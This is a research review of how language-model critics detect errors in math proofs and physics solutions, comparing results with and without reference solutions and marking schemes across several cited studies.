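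The measurement would not be hard on ProcessBench, because most of its problems have known final answers. It would be harder on proof benchmarks such as Hard2Verify, because someone would have to grade the critic's own proofs.

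## What changes when the critic is given a solution

The doctoral-level annotators who labeled ProcessBench hesitated over their verdicts until Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. If people with that training hesitate without a solution, critics may need one too. Even with the references, the first three annotators agreed less than half the time on the flawed Omni-MATH cases.

A critic that has a correct solution no longer needs to solve the problem, so if solving is the bottleneck, most of its mistakes should disappear. In the earlier example with s = 0.4 and c = 0.2, the re-solver's formulas imply that a correct reference would raise the acceptance rate from 40% to 100%, but the detection rate only from 88% to 100%. A re-solver should therefore improve mainly at accepting correct work. A step checker should gain less overall, although it might still look up a fact or a theorem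 in the reference.

Krumdick and colleagues found very large gains on finance questions, where the reference often contained a rule that the critic lacked. The gains on olympiad proofs are smaller.

### Olympiad proofs with planted errors

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* tests critics on 48 candidate proofs, made by planting errors such as logical gaps and misapplied theorems in reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts graded the proofs from 0 to 7. Each critic graded them with no help, and again with the reference solution and a marking scheme that lists the points for each part of the proof.

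The study measures agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, in which a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement. Agreement between the two experts was 0.76. Without help, the best critic reached 0.53. With the reference and marking scheme, every critic stayed below 0.70, and the average gain was only 0.06.

The table shows 10 of the 14 configurations that graded the proofs both ways. Its figures are averages over single attempts. "Generosity" is how many points higher the critic's grades were than the experts', on average.

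| Critic | Agreement, no help | Agreement, with help | Generosity, no help | Generosity, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning | 0.40 | 0.63 | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no reasoning | 0.07 | 0.23 | −2.5 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 0.46 | 0.61 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no reasoning | 0.05 | 0.29 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.56 | −0.6 | +1.0 |
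| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.37 | 0.47 | +1.6 | +1.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.46 | 0.42 | −0.1 | +1.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.37 | 0.28 | −1.0 | +1.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.45 | 0.29 | −0.2 | +1.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.18 | 0.08 | +1.0 | +2.9 |

The last four critics in the table did worse when given a reference solution. The researchers found that when the smaller models failed, they often couldn't follow the reference and invented claims instead. The test used only 48 proofs from six problems, so small differences mean little, but Qwen3.5-27B's drop is too large to dismiss for that reason.

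Thirteen of the 14 configurations also graded more generously. The researchers suggest that a marking scheme leads small models to award most of the points on each line. The way the proofs were made probably contributes too, because each candidate is an edited copy of a correct solution and matches the reference except in a few lines. A critic that compares the two loosely will give nearly full marks, so having a reference can make an error harder to find, even though it can also help.

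### Separating the solution from the marking scheme

That study always supplied the reference solution and the marking scheme together. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) tested them separately. Experts graded 435 proofs written by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for 145 competition problems. Six critics then graded the same proofs under four conditions. The table gives each critic's average distance from the experts' grade, in points out of 7, so lower is better. GPT-4o is the only critic that isn't a reasoning model.

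| Critic | No help | Reference only | Marking scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

Seeing a correct reference solution reduced every critic's error, but not by much for most. o3 came within one point of the experts' grade on 49.5% of the proofs without the reference and on 65.3% with it. Experts who graded the same proof came within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. On this measure, the reference closed about two-fifths of the gap between o3 and the experts, and about a quarter of the gap for GPT-5. If solving the problem had been the main obstacle, the reference should have closed most of the gap.

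The marking scheme helped much more, for reasons that have little to do with finding errors. The experts had graded with the same scheme, so a critic given it also had their rules for dividing the points. o3's accuracy fell when Ma and colleagues gave it a different scheme for the same problems.

A marking scheme also contains much of the solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes from the reference solutions. For a problem about the roots of a polynomial, the scheme awards two points for a pigeonhole argument, two for deducing that consecutive coefficients are zero, and two for proving a lemma about such polynomials, which gives the critic the outline of a proof. That may be why adding the full reference solution to the scheme helped only o3, while the other five critics did slightly or clearly worse than with the scheme alone.

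Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, found the same thing while choosing a critic to train a small theorem-proving model. They tested three configurations of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models on four solutions to each of 60 problems. Giving the critic a reference solution along with the marking scheme slightly increased the grading error in all three, for example from 1.19 to 1.26 points for gpt-oss-20B at medium reasoning. The differences are small, and the grades treated as correct came from Gemini 3 Pro instead of people. But the error measure ignores any tendency to grade all the solutions to a problem too high or too low, so a change in overall generosity can't explain the result.

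*RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) added the two kinds of help in sequence, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the critic. For each candidate, the critic picked the most similar group of human solutions from a set collected on a mathematics forum. On proofs from two 2025 olympiads, agreement with human graders (weighted kappa again) was 0.36 without help, 0.42 with the reference, and 0.67 when the critic also wrote a marking scheme from that reference. On 90 harder problems from International Mathematical Olympiad shortlists, the figures were 0.43, 0.55 and 0.70.

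Here the critic wrote its own marking scheme, so the gain can't come from seeing the experts' scheme. Working out the solution's main steps and how many marks each was worth helped the critic more than having the solution did.

Mahdavi and colleagues found that even without help, the critic could tell complete proofs from incomplete ones quite well. But it had trouble judging how close an incomplete proof was to complete, and gave even worthless proofs about three points or more. Grading studies are therefore a limited measure of error-finding, because a critic that spots the fatal error in a proof but awards four points instead of one is still rated as judging badly. Much of the benefit of references and marking schemes in these studies probably comes from more accurate partial credit.

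### Whether help makes critics fairer or stricter

Ma and colleagues found that giving o3 both the reference solution and the marking scheme mainly stopped it from giving credit to bad proofs. Without this help, o3 scored weak proofs, which experts had graded 0 to 2, 1.7 points too high on average. Good proofs, graded 5 to 7, gained only 0.8 points from the help. If critics work by re-solving, a solution should instead mostly raise the grades they give to good proofs.

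This fits a critic that reads a plausible argument, finds no decisive flaw, and can't tell how much remains to be proved, which is roughly the explanation Ma and colleagues give. A critic that failed to solve the problem and then rejected whatever differed from its own attempt would already have been harsh on weak proofs. The comparison is limited because the marking scheme contributed to both changes and many of these problems have no final answer to compare.

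The planted-error study found the opposite. Most critics graded too harshly without a reference solution and too generously with one. This is closer to the re-solver's pattern, but the critics overcorrected. GPT-5's grades went from 0.6 points below the experts' to 1.0 above them. The results probably differ because the proofs came from different sources. Models wrote Ma and colleagues' proofs independently, often using an approach that fails, and a reference makes such a failure obvious. The planted-error proofs were edited copies of the reference, so most of their text was correct. Critics in both studies seem to have compared the proof with the reference, which worked well when a flawed proof looked different from it and badly when it looked similar.

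Giving a critic a reference solution also didn't remove its leniency toward its own work. With both kinds of help, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own proofs 1.4 points too high on average, compared with 0.5 points for DeepSeek-R1's proofs and almost nothing for o3's. Gemini's proofs may simply be more persuasive, since DeepSeek-R1 also over-scored them by 1.0 points. But Gemini no longer had to rely on its own solution, so repeating the same failed attempt can't fully explain why it missed these flaws. It must also have had trouble spotting them when it read the proofs.

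### How much of reasoning critics' lead survives

If reasoning critics lead because they are better at solving the problems, their lead should shrink when every critic is given the solution. When Sun and colleagues had critics choose between a right and a wrong answer, providing an answer key eliminated a 13-point lead, but results on proofs are different.

The planted-error study tested two DeepSeek models with reasoning switched on and off, so each comparison used the same underlying model. Without the reference solution and marking scheme, reasoning raised agreement with the experts by 0.33 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 0.40 for DeepSeek-V3.2. With them, it raised agreement by 0.40 and 0.32, respectively. The average gain was 0.36 in both conditions, so having the solution didn't make reasoning less useful on average.

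In Ma and colleagues' data, o3's error was 1.32 points smaller than GPT-4o's without help and 1.04 points smaller when both had the reference solution, so o3's lead shrank by about a fifth. Part of GPT-4o's error came from a general tendency to score too high. Measuring only whether a critic ranks each problem's proofs in the right order removes the effect of this tendency, and on that measure o3's lead shrank by about two-fifths. GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o shrank by between a fifth and a quarter on either measure.

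These figures are the most direct evidence so far on how much of the gain comes from solving the problem, at least for grading proofs. They suggest that solving accounts for less than half of the gain. However, o3 and GPT-4o differ in more than reasoning, and reasoning doesn't guarantee higher accuracy, since DeepSeek-R1 was barely more accurate than GPT-4o without the reference solution and less accurate when both had it.

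Step checking does not account for all of the remaining lead either. The critic also has to compare the proof with the reference, which means matching up the two arguments, recognizing a lemma that appears in another form, and deciding whether a difference is an error. A reasoning critic could do this more carefully than an ordinary one. The results count against the simpler idea that reasoning critics are better mainly because they can produce a solution.

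### Locating the error with the solution in hand

Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, gave six models flawed solutions and asked for the first wrong step, with and without a reference solution. The test used 1,002 flawed solutions to grade-school problems and 2,077 to competition problems from PRM800K. Because every solution was flawed, a critic couldn't lose points by rejecting a correct one. All six are non-reasoning models from before reasoning models became common.

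In a third condition, the critic first used the reference to rewrite the candidate, keeping its method and changing only what was necessary. It then used this corrected version as the reference. The table gives the results on the competition problems in percent and the share of those problems each critic could solve. Guessing a step at random would be right 9.5% of the time.

| Critic | Problems solved | Location, no reference | Location, reference | Location, corrected version |
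|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.2 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9 | 24.5 | 34.2 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 69.8 | 24.1 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 76.2 | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 85.4 | 42.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 87.3 | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |

Even when given a correct solution, no critic located half of the errors. The results were better on grade-school problems, where GPT-4o found 63.6% of the errors with the solution, up from 54.5% without it, but still missed more than a third.

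GPT-4o's location accuracy on the competition problems rose 4.4 points when it was given a reference solution. GPT-4o may already have been using its own solution on the 76% of problems it could solve. If so, the reference helped only on the other 24%, and accuracy there would have to rise by about 19 points to produce the whole gain. Failing to solve those problems may well have made their errors harder to find, but it can't explain why GPT-4o still missed 56% of the errors when it had the solution.

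One reason is that a reference often takes a different route, as in the cosine example, where a re-solver that finished in one line had nothing to compare. Srivatsa and colleagues give a problem about the number of kitchens in a space station. The reference solves it in three steps. The student's solution introduces an unknown x and takes six steps, and no intermediate value matches the reference until the fourth. The student correctly found the number of kitchens in one section but forgot to calculate the total. A version of the solution that keeps the student's x makes this omission easy to locate, while the reference does not.

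The corrected version helped most critics, which suggests that poor alignment was part of the difficulty. But to rewrite a solution with as few changes as possible, a critic has to decide where the first change is needed, which is where the first error is. The improvement may come from the extra step of looking for that error rather than from the better reference.

Qwen2.5-Math-72B was the best solver of competition problems but one of the worst at locating errors. When it rewrote a candidate solution, it often left the original mistake in place and added false deductions later so that the final answer came out right. In one case, it failed to correct a step that it could do correctly when solving the problem on its own. Being able to do a step is evidently a different skill from noticing that someone else has done it wrong, at least in a model trained so heavily on solving problems.

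Srivatsa and colleagues also checked whether critics located errors better on problems they had solved, and found only a weak link that was not significant at the 1% level. A test on 1,002 solutions to grade-school problems could still miss a modest effect. For example, a critic that solves 85% of the problems and locates half of the errors could be about 11 percentage points more accurate on the problems it had solved than on the rest, without the difference being significant at the 1% level.

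A correct solution was clearly not enough for these critics, but they are old models and answered from a short prompt. A reasoning critic can compare the reference with the solution it is checking before it answers, so it might do much better.

### One right answer or many acceptable ones

Reference solutions vary in how closely they match other correct work. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) compared two extremes outside mathematics, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the critic.

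On factual questions with a single correct answer, the critic's balanced accuracy was 64.5% when it saw only the question and the proposed answer. It rose to 85.2% with a passage containing the relevant facts, and to 91.9% with the correct answer as a reference. Some of the accuracy with the reference is trivial, because a correct answer repeats the reference. But the critic also caught 88.2% of the false answers with the reference, compared with 85.0% with the passage.

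News summaries gave the opposite result. When the critic had only the original article, its balanced accuracy in spotting false sentences was 76.9%. When Kumar and colleagues added a correct human-written summary, balanced accuracy fell to 61.8%, and the share of true sentences wrongly flagged rose from 31% to 70%. A summary leaves out most of the article, and two good summaries leave out different things. The critic apparently treated whatever was missing from the human-written summary as unsupported, even when the article supported it.

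Mathematics has both kinds of task. A final answer is like the factual question, which helps explain why Sun and colleagues' answer key was so effective. A proof is closer to the summary, since there may be several valid ways to prove the same theorem. Ma and colleagues told some critics to penalize any departure from the marking scheme and others to give equal credit for valid alternatives. o3 was more accurate with the flexible instruction, with an error of 0.96 points compared with 1.10 for the strict one, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini did better with the strict one. Perhaps only the strongest critics can judge an unfamiliar proof on its merits, and weaker ones do better when they compare it with the marking scheme.

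This also matters for critics that produce their own solution, because even a correct solution is only one of the acceptable ones. A critic that relied on its own too heavily would reject valid proofs that use a different approach.

### References that are wrong

A wrong reference creates a conflict between the supplied answer and the critic's own. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) told 13 models to judge answers to short factual questions only by the reference, then replaced the reference with a false one. For a question whose answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, one false reference named another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, and another named Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer.

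Each model judged two answers to every question, the true one and one that matched the false reference. A model that followed the instructions would reject the true answer and accept the false one. The table gives accuracy in percent on SciQ, a set of science questions. The false reference there was a random answer of the same general type.

| Judge | True reference | False reference |
|---|---|---|
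| GPT-4o (ordinary) | 98.5 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3-30B (ordinary) | 98.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-30B in thinking mode (reasoning) | 99.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 97.6 | 95.3 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the judges relied more on their own knowledge than on the reference, because accuracy hardly changed when the false reference was the judge's own answer. But a judge that used only its own knowledge would score 0% with a false reference, since it would accept the true answer and reject the one that matched the reference. Rejecting both would give a score near 50%, and most of the extra mistakes were indeed rejections of answers that matched the false reference. The ordinary judges seem to have accepted an answer only if it agreed with both the reference and their own knowledge.

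Ordinary models compare answers with their own even when given a reference answer and told to use it. The reasoning models did this much less and were better at setting their own answer aside, even when the reference was false. We would expect the opposite if reasoning critics depended more heavily on their own answers.

That doesn't mean they would set it aside when looking for errors in mathematics. These questions need recall and hardly any working, and the test rewards following the instruction to judge by the reference. GPT-5's 95.3% shows that it can do so even when it presumably knows the reference is false. A more informative test would give a math critic a flawed reference solution without vouching for it, and check whether the critic rejects correct work, notices the flaw, or does neither.

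### Taking away the chance to solve

The opposite experiment is to keep the critic from forming an answer at all. A critic may solve the problem even when instructed not to. Kumar and colleagues tried the more forceful method of hiding the question, though for another purpose.

Kumar and colleagues expected hiding the question to hurt the critic's performance. On the factual questions, its balanced accuracy instead rose by 14.5 points. With no source to consult, the critic wrongly flagged 54% of the correct answers when it could see the question, but only 20% when the question was hidden. Their explanation is that seeing the question prompted the critic to recall its own answer and reject any that disagreed, which is the characteristic mistake of a pure re-solver. However, they also changed the prompt's wording when they hid the question, so they can't be sure what caused the improvement.

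The result comes from one critic that was recalling facts. Hiding the problem would be much more damaging in mathematics, because a critic that can't see the problem can check a claimed identity such as cos θ = cos(180° − θ) but can't tell whether the solver misread a condition. In the dataset of grade-school solutions that Srivatsa and colleagues used, 29% of the errors are labeled as misunderstandings of the question.

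### Learning from critiques made with references

A reference solution can also help train a critic that will work without one. For the planted-error study, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 use reference solutions and marking schemes to write 200 flawed proofs, each with an explanation of the grade it deserved. They fine-tuned two Qwen3.5 models on these proofs and explanations, with reasoning switched off, and tested them on proofs made the same way.

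| Critic | With reference and marking scheme, before | After | With no help, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.36 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 0.06 |

Training raised both models' agreement scores when they graded with a reference, but without one they still did little better than chance. The larger model's grades without a reference were 3.4 points too low on average before training and 0.2 points too high afterward, so it mostly learned to grade less severely.

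Khalifa et al. and Yang et al. used step-by-step critiques and human labels for individual steps, and got much larger gains in critics that had no reference when they judged. The tasks and models differ too much for a fair comparison, and 200 proofs is a small training set. But an explanation written with the answer in view may teach a model to use an answer without teaching it to find errors when it doesn't have one.

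## Wrong steps that a comparison of answers cannot reveal

Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 is an invalid step, but it gives the correct answer, 1/4. A critic that works out 1/4 for itself and compares answers will accept this solution, while a critic that checks the step will reject it. Solutions with a right answer and a wrong step are therefore the cleanest test of whether critics find errors by re-solving the problem or by checking the steps, since a critic that only compares answers will reject such a solution only when it gets the problem wrong itself.

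The fraction example comes from *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which sorts such flaws in a small model's solutions into six types. The model might divide by x without ruling out zero, or assume without proof that a triangle is equilateral when it happens to be. In a "miracle step", the right answer appears after working that doesn't lead to it.

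### How common these cases are

For each part of ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues picked equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, and annotators looked for errors in both. The second column of the table shows how many of the solutions with right answers had a wrong step. The third column shows the most errors a critic could detect by comparing final answers, even if it solved every problem.

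| Source | Right-answer solutions with a wrong step | Ceiling for comparing answers | Errors o1-mini located |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7 of 200 (3.5%) | 96.6% | 88.9% |
| MATH | 94 of 500 (18.8%) | 84.2% | 83.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 161 of 500 (32.2%) | 75.6% | 80.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 259 of 500 (51.8%) | 65.9% | 74.8% |

On the two hardest sources, o1-mini located more errors than a perfect comparison of answers could detect. Omni-MATH has 759 flawed solutions, and o1-mini located the error in about 568. Only 500 of the 759 have a wrong answer, so at least 68 of the errors it located were in solutions with right answers. The true number is probably much higher, because it would be 68 only if o1-mini had located the error in every wrong-answer solution. If it located 80% of those, it also located about 65% of the errors in solutions with right answers.

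Failing to solve the problems can't explain these rejections, because o1-mini also accepted 92% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions. So o1-mini, the best critic of 2024, did more than compare final answers. GPT-4o and QwQ-32B-Preview both scored below the ceiling, so their scores don't show how they found errors.

The solutions in ProcessBench come from open models of 2024, but newer models also reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues chose 32 questions for which all of their small model's correct answers had used flawed reasoning. GPT-5 answered 29 of them correctly, but 4 of those answers used flawed reasoning. For o4-mini, it was 12 of 25 correct answers. These questions were unusually likely to produce correct answers with flawed reasoning, so the rates should be lower on other questions.

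### Grading steps without writing a solution

A month after ProcessBench, the Qwen team's *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reported accuracy on the right-answer cases separately, but only for process reward models. These models score each step without writing any working, so they can't write out a solution to compare with the candidate's. The table gives location accuracy in percent, averaged over MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The right-answer column comes from the paper, and the wrong-answer column is calculated from its overall figures.

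| Process reward model | Trained on | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | outcome estimates that a critic model confirmed | 69 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | the same | 60 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | human labels for each step | 38 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | outcome estimates only | 11 | 5 |

The first three models found errors almost as often in solutions with right final answers as in solutions with wrong ones. The best of them located about two-thirds of the errors in each group and accepted about 83% of the sound solutions. This is good evidence that a model can find wrong steps without writing out a solution. These models were built from models that solve problems well, so they may have some sense of the answer without working it out. But knowing the final answer would not help them find an error in a solution that reaches it.

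The last model learned from a different kind of label, an outcome estimate, which rates a step by whether another model can still reach the right answer from it. A wrong step that doesn't prevent a right answer therefore counts as correct, so the model learns to overlook such errors. Zhang and colleagues also found that four older models gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. The final step usually contains the answer, so these models were largely judging the answer rather than the individual steps.

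Models that do write out their reasoning can find these errors too. Mang and colleagues prompted two of them to look for the six types of flaw in solutions with correct answers. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is high only if a critic catches most of the flawed solutions and most of its objections are justified. Qwen3-4B, a small model, scored 0.55, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.90 against expert judgments. The solutions came from a 4-billion-parameter model, so their flaws may have been fairly obvious.

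### Frontier critics on physics problems

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested newer critics on newer solutions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Physicists and AI models then looked for the first false step in each solution, and the lead author settled their disagreements. Of the 237 solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but contained a false step.

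Eight critics judged the solutions without seeing the correct answers. Some were weak and one objected to almost everything, so the results of the two strongest are more informative than the averages. The published rates imply that Anthropic's Fable 5 rejected 83% of the solutions with wrong answers, between 30% and 50% of those with right answers but a false step, and 4% of the sound ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the corresponding figures were 84%, a little over half, and 18%.

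A strict critic rejects sound solutions too. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-8B agreed that a result was correct but marked the step wrong because it used a decimal approximation of √8. Strictness therefore can't explain why Fable 5 rejected many more of the flawed solutions than the sound ones. Comparing answers can't explain it either, since the solutions in both groups reach the right answer.

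Both critics still did much worse when the answer was right. This may be partly because they relied on the answer, but the errors were also less serious. Of the 24, eight were in exploratory work or were later repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips that did not affect the conclusion. Some verifiers are designed in a way that would let many of these pass. For example, *OPV* (2025), a verifier of long solutions, is prompted to treat a step as correct if the solution later fixes it.

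Only two of the 24 errors undermined the argument for the answer. In one, the question asked whether a mute on a violin's bridge moves a certain resonance frequency up or down. The solution correctly answered "down", but its argument was about the resonance's amplitude rather than its frequency. Two cases are far too few to measure how well critics catch this kind of failure.

Telling the critics the correct answer raised the average detection rate on wrong-answer solutions by 30 percentage points, to about 95%. The rate showed no sign of improving on the 24 right-answer solutions, where it fell by 8 points (95% interval from a 20-point fall to a 3-point rise). Yeadon and colleagues also calculated that simply comparing final answers with the correct ones would give a balanced accuracy of 88.8%, higher than Fable 5's 84.4% without the answer, even though this method catches none of the 24.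 High accuracy in judging whole solutions is therefore weak evidence that a critic checks the steps.

In another experiment, seven of the critics judged wrong-answer solutions after being told that the wrong answer was correct. In 177 cases, the critic had earlier named the exact first false step. The critics accepted the solution in 98 of these cases when the prompt gave the false answer, compared with 2 when it gave the true one. When the prompt gave a false answer that conflicted with a sound solution, the critics' rejection rate rose by 58 percentage points, and 83% of the new objections blamed a step in the working rather than the conclusion.

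The prompt said that the answer was known to be correct, so it was reasonable for the critics to give it weight. But the result is a reason to read critiques with caution, because a critic that names a particular step may have started from a mismatch in the answers and then looked for an error to explain it. A critic that re-solves the problem and gets a wrong answer could do the same if it relies on that answer.

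### Comparing derivations

These tests don't rule out a critic that re-solves the problem and compares its working with the candidate's, as in the cosine example. Mang and colleagues describe a solution that finds x = −5 when the true value is 5, but still gives the correct answer because the question asks only for |x|. A critic that solves for x will notice the difference, but one that reaches x² = 25 and concludes that |x| = 5 has no value of x to compare.

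A critic that treats every difference between its own solution and the candidate's as an error will reject sound work when the candidate takes a different valid route. If it ignores the differences whenever the answers agree, it is only comparing answers. To do better, it has to check the steps where the two solutions differ. Comparison also fails when both solutions leave out the same thing, such as checking that x isn't zero before dividing by it.

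A critic that compares derivations should therefore do best on solutions that follow its own route. Researchers could test this by planting the same errors in solutions that take the critic's usual route and in solutions that don't. o1-mini's results on Omni-MATH and Fable 5's results on physics are consistent with either checking steps or comparing derivations.

A more visible effect of comparing only the answers is that critics tend to place the error too late. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write critiques with a reference solution in view. It often approved every intermediate step and then marked the last one wrong because the answers differed. In the physics study, giving critics the correct answer raised the share of errors placed too late from 21% to 35%, though they also located more errors exactly.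 A critic that re-solved the problem and compared only the answers would probably also tend to place errors too late.

### Requiring a working correction

As the perfect-square problem showed, a critic can reject a step for a bad reason. In one of Tang and colleagues' cases, a critic correctly flagged step 2 of a solution to a handshake problem but misunderstood the mistake, and its corrected solution gave 22 handshakes instead of 12. Another critic found the faulty step in a problem about a triangle's medians but missed that the solution had misapplied the Pythagorean theorem.

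Tang and colleagues therefore changed the scoring of ProcessBench so that a critic gets credit for finding an error only if it also supplies a correction that reaches the right answer. They also began accepting a step next to the labeled one, because an error can often reasonably belong to either of two neighboring steps. The table compares the scores under the two rules. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's standard scores use a majority of eight answers, so the comparison is cleaner for o1-mini.

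| Source | Qwen2.5-72B, standard | Qwen2.5-72B, with correction | o1-mini, standard | o1-mini, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 68.9 | 93.2 | 88.0 |
| MATH | 61.8 | 50.9 | 88.9 | 81.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 54.6 | 25.5 | 87.2 | 53.0 |
| Omni-MATH | 52.2 | 20.0 | 82.4 | 38.6 |

The drop is small on easy problems and very large on hard ones. If o1-mini still accepted 92% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions, a score of 38.6 means that it both found and corrected about 24% of the errors. It located 75% in the standard test, so it apparently located about half of all the errors but could not produce a working correction for them.

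Some of those may have been lucky picks, like the handshake case. But the stricter rule also penalizes a critic that correctly spots a false identity and then can't finish the problem, which would be step checking without the ability to solve. We can't tell lucky picks from step checking by the scores, and the prompts also differed. Requiring a correction removes credit for bad explanations but makes the score depend much more on solving the problem.

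### Contradictions in the problem itself

Re-solving can also miss a fault in the problem itself. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving Versus Verifying*, gave six models US tax cases with a contradictory statement added. In one, Alice and her husband file both jointly and separately in the same year. The models had to calculate the tax, or return no answer if the facts didn't determine it. In a separate call, each model had to say whether the facts were complete and consistent, without calculating anything.

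The table gives percentages for 91 original cases and 108 contradictory ones. The first four models reasoned before answering, and the last two answered directly.

| Model | Original cases solved | Contradictory cases, declined to answer | Contradictory cases, flagged when checking | Original cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 96.7 | 1.2 | 77.2 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 93.4 | 14.8 | 75.3 | 0.7 |
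| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6 | 4.6 | 79.9 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89.4 | 0.0 | 83.0 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.7 | 7.4 | 68.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.9 | 43.2 | 77.2 | 4.4 |

The four good solvers gave the original case's answer on 63% to 76% of the contradictory cases, as if the added sentence weren't there. GPT-5 mini calculated Alice's tax as $6,621 with and without the contradiction. When it only had to check the facts, it pointed out that they had her filing in two contradictory ways. A critic that re-solved this problem and compared answers would accept a candidate solution that had overlooked the same contradiction.

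Part of the difference comes from the instructions, because the checking prompt offered "contradiction" as one of three possible labels and the solving prompt didn't mention contradictions. On average the models also wrongly labeled 80% of the original cases as missing a fact, so only the contradiction label was reliable. Although the models weren't judging anyone's solution, the study shows that a model can solve a problem well without noticing a fault that it can detect when it looks for one. Solving the problem repeatedly was a poor substitute for checking, since disagreement among three attempts exposed only 11% to 35% of the contradictions for the four good solvers.

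### Proofs without a final answer

A proof usually has no final answer to compare, so proofs test whether reasoning critics keep their lead without one. About 79% of the solutions in Hard2Verify are for open-ended problems, and the critics saw no reference solutions. The table shows how well some of the critics did when Pandit and colleagues asked them directly for the first wrong step. The last column gives their scores when that step was identified from their verdicts on every step.

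| Critic | Type | Location accuracy | Acceptance rate | Score | Score, judging every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | reasoning | 62.7 | 78.6 | 69.7 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | reasoning | 52.5 | 52.4 | 52.5 | 62.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | reasoning | 49.4 | 78.6 | 60.6 | 64.8 |
| o3 | reasoning | 46.8 | 73.8 | 57.3 | 60.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 32.3 | 76.2 | 45.4 | 52.0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | reasoning | 30.4 | 88.1 | 45.2 | 33.6 |
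| Claude Sonnet 4 | reasoning | 25.9 | 81.0 | 39.3 | 38.6 |
| Kimi K2 | ordinary | 19.6 | 78.6 | 31.4 | 23.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | ordinary | 12.0 | 92.9 | 21.3 | 11.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | ordinary | 10.1 | 42.9 | 16.4 | 10.7 |

Every reasoning critic in the table located more errors than any ordinary critic, and the best located three times as many as the best ordinary one. Comparing final answers can't account for most of this. GPT-5 located 99 of the 158 errors, but only 43 of the 200 solutions were for problems that aren't open-ended, so at least 56 of the errors it located were in proofs for open-ended problems. Comparing those proofs with GPT-5's own would have been unreliable, for the reasons given above.

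Most of the stronger critics did better when told to judge every step, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10 points. Pandit and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes a critic inspect each step more closely. If so, these critics could check steps better than they did when asked only for the first error. Seed-OSS-36B and the ordinary critics in the table did worse with the instruction, perhaps because it leads weak critics to approve nearly every step.

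Some systems already rely on checking proofs without a reference. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes one for International Mathematical Olympiad problems. A verifier checks each proof step by step and separates critical errors, which are false claims or clear fallacies, from gaps in justification. The model then revises the proof, and the system accepts it only if it passes the verifier consistently. The developers observed that the verifier seldom missed critical errors and that its false alarms did little harm, because a further review could remove them.

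Hard2Verify's results suggest being more cautious about relying on any single check, but repeated checks can make up for some misses. If a verifier catches a flaw 80% of the time and its misses are independent, a flawed proof will pass five checks in a row about once in 3,000 attempts. Repeated checks won't help if the verifier cannot detect that kind of flaw.

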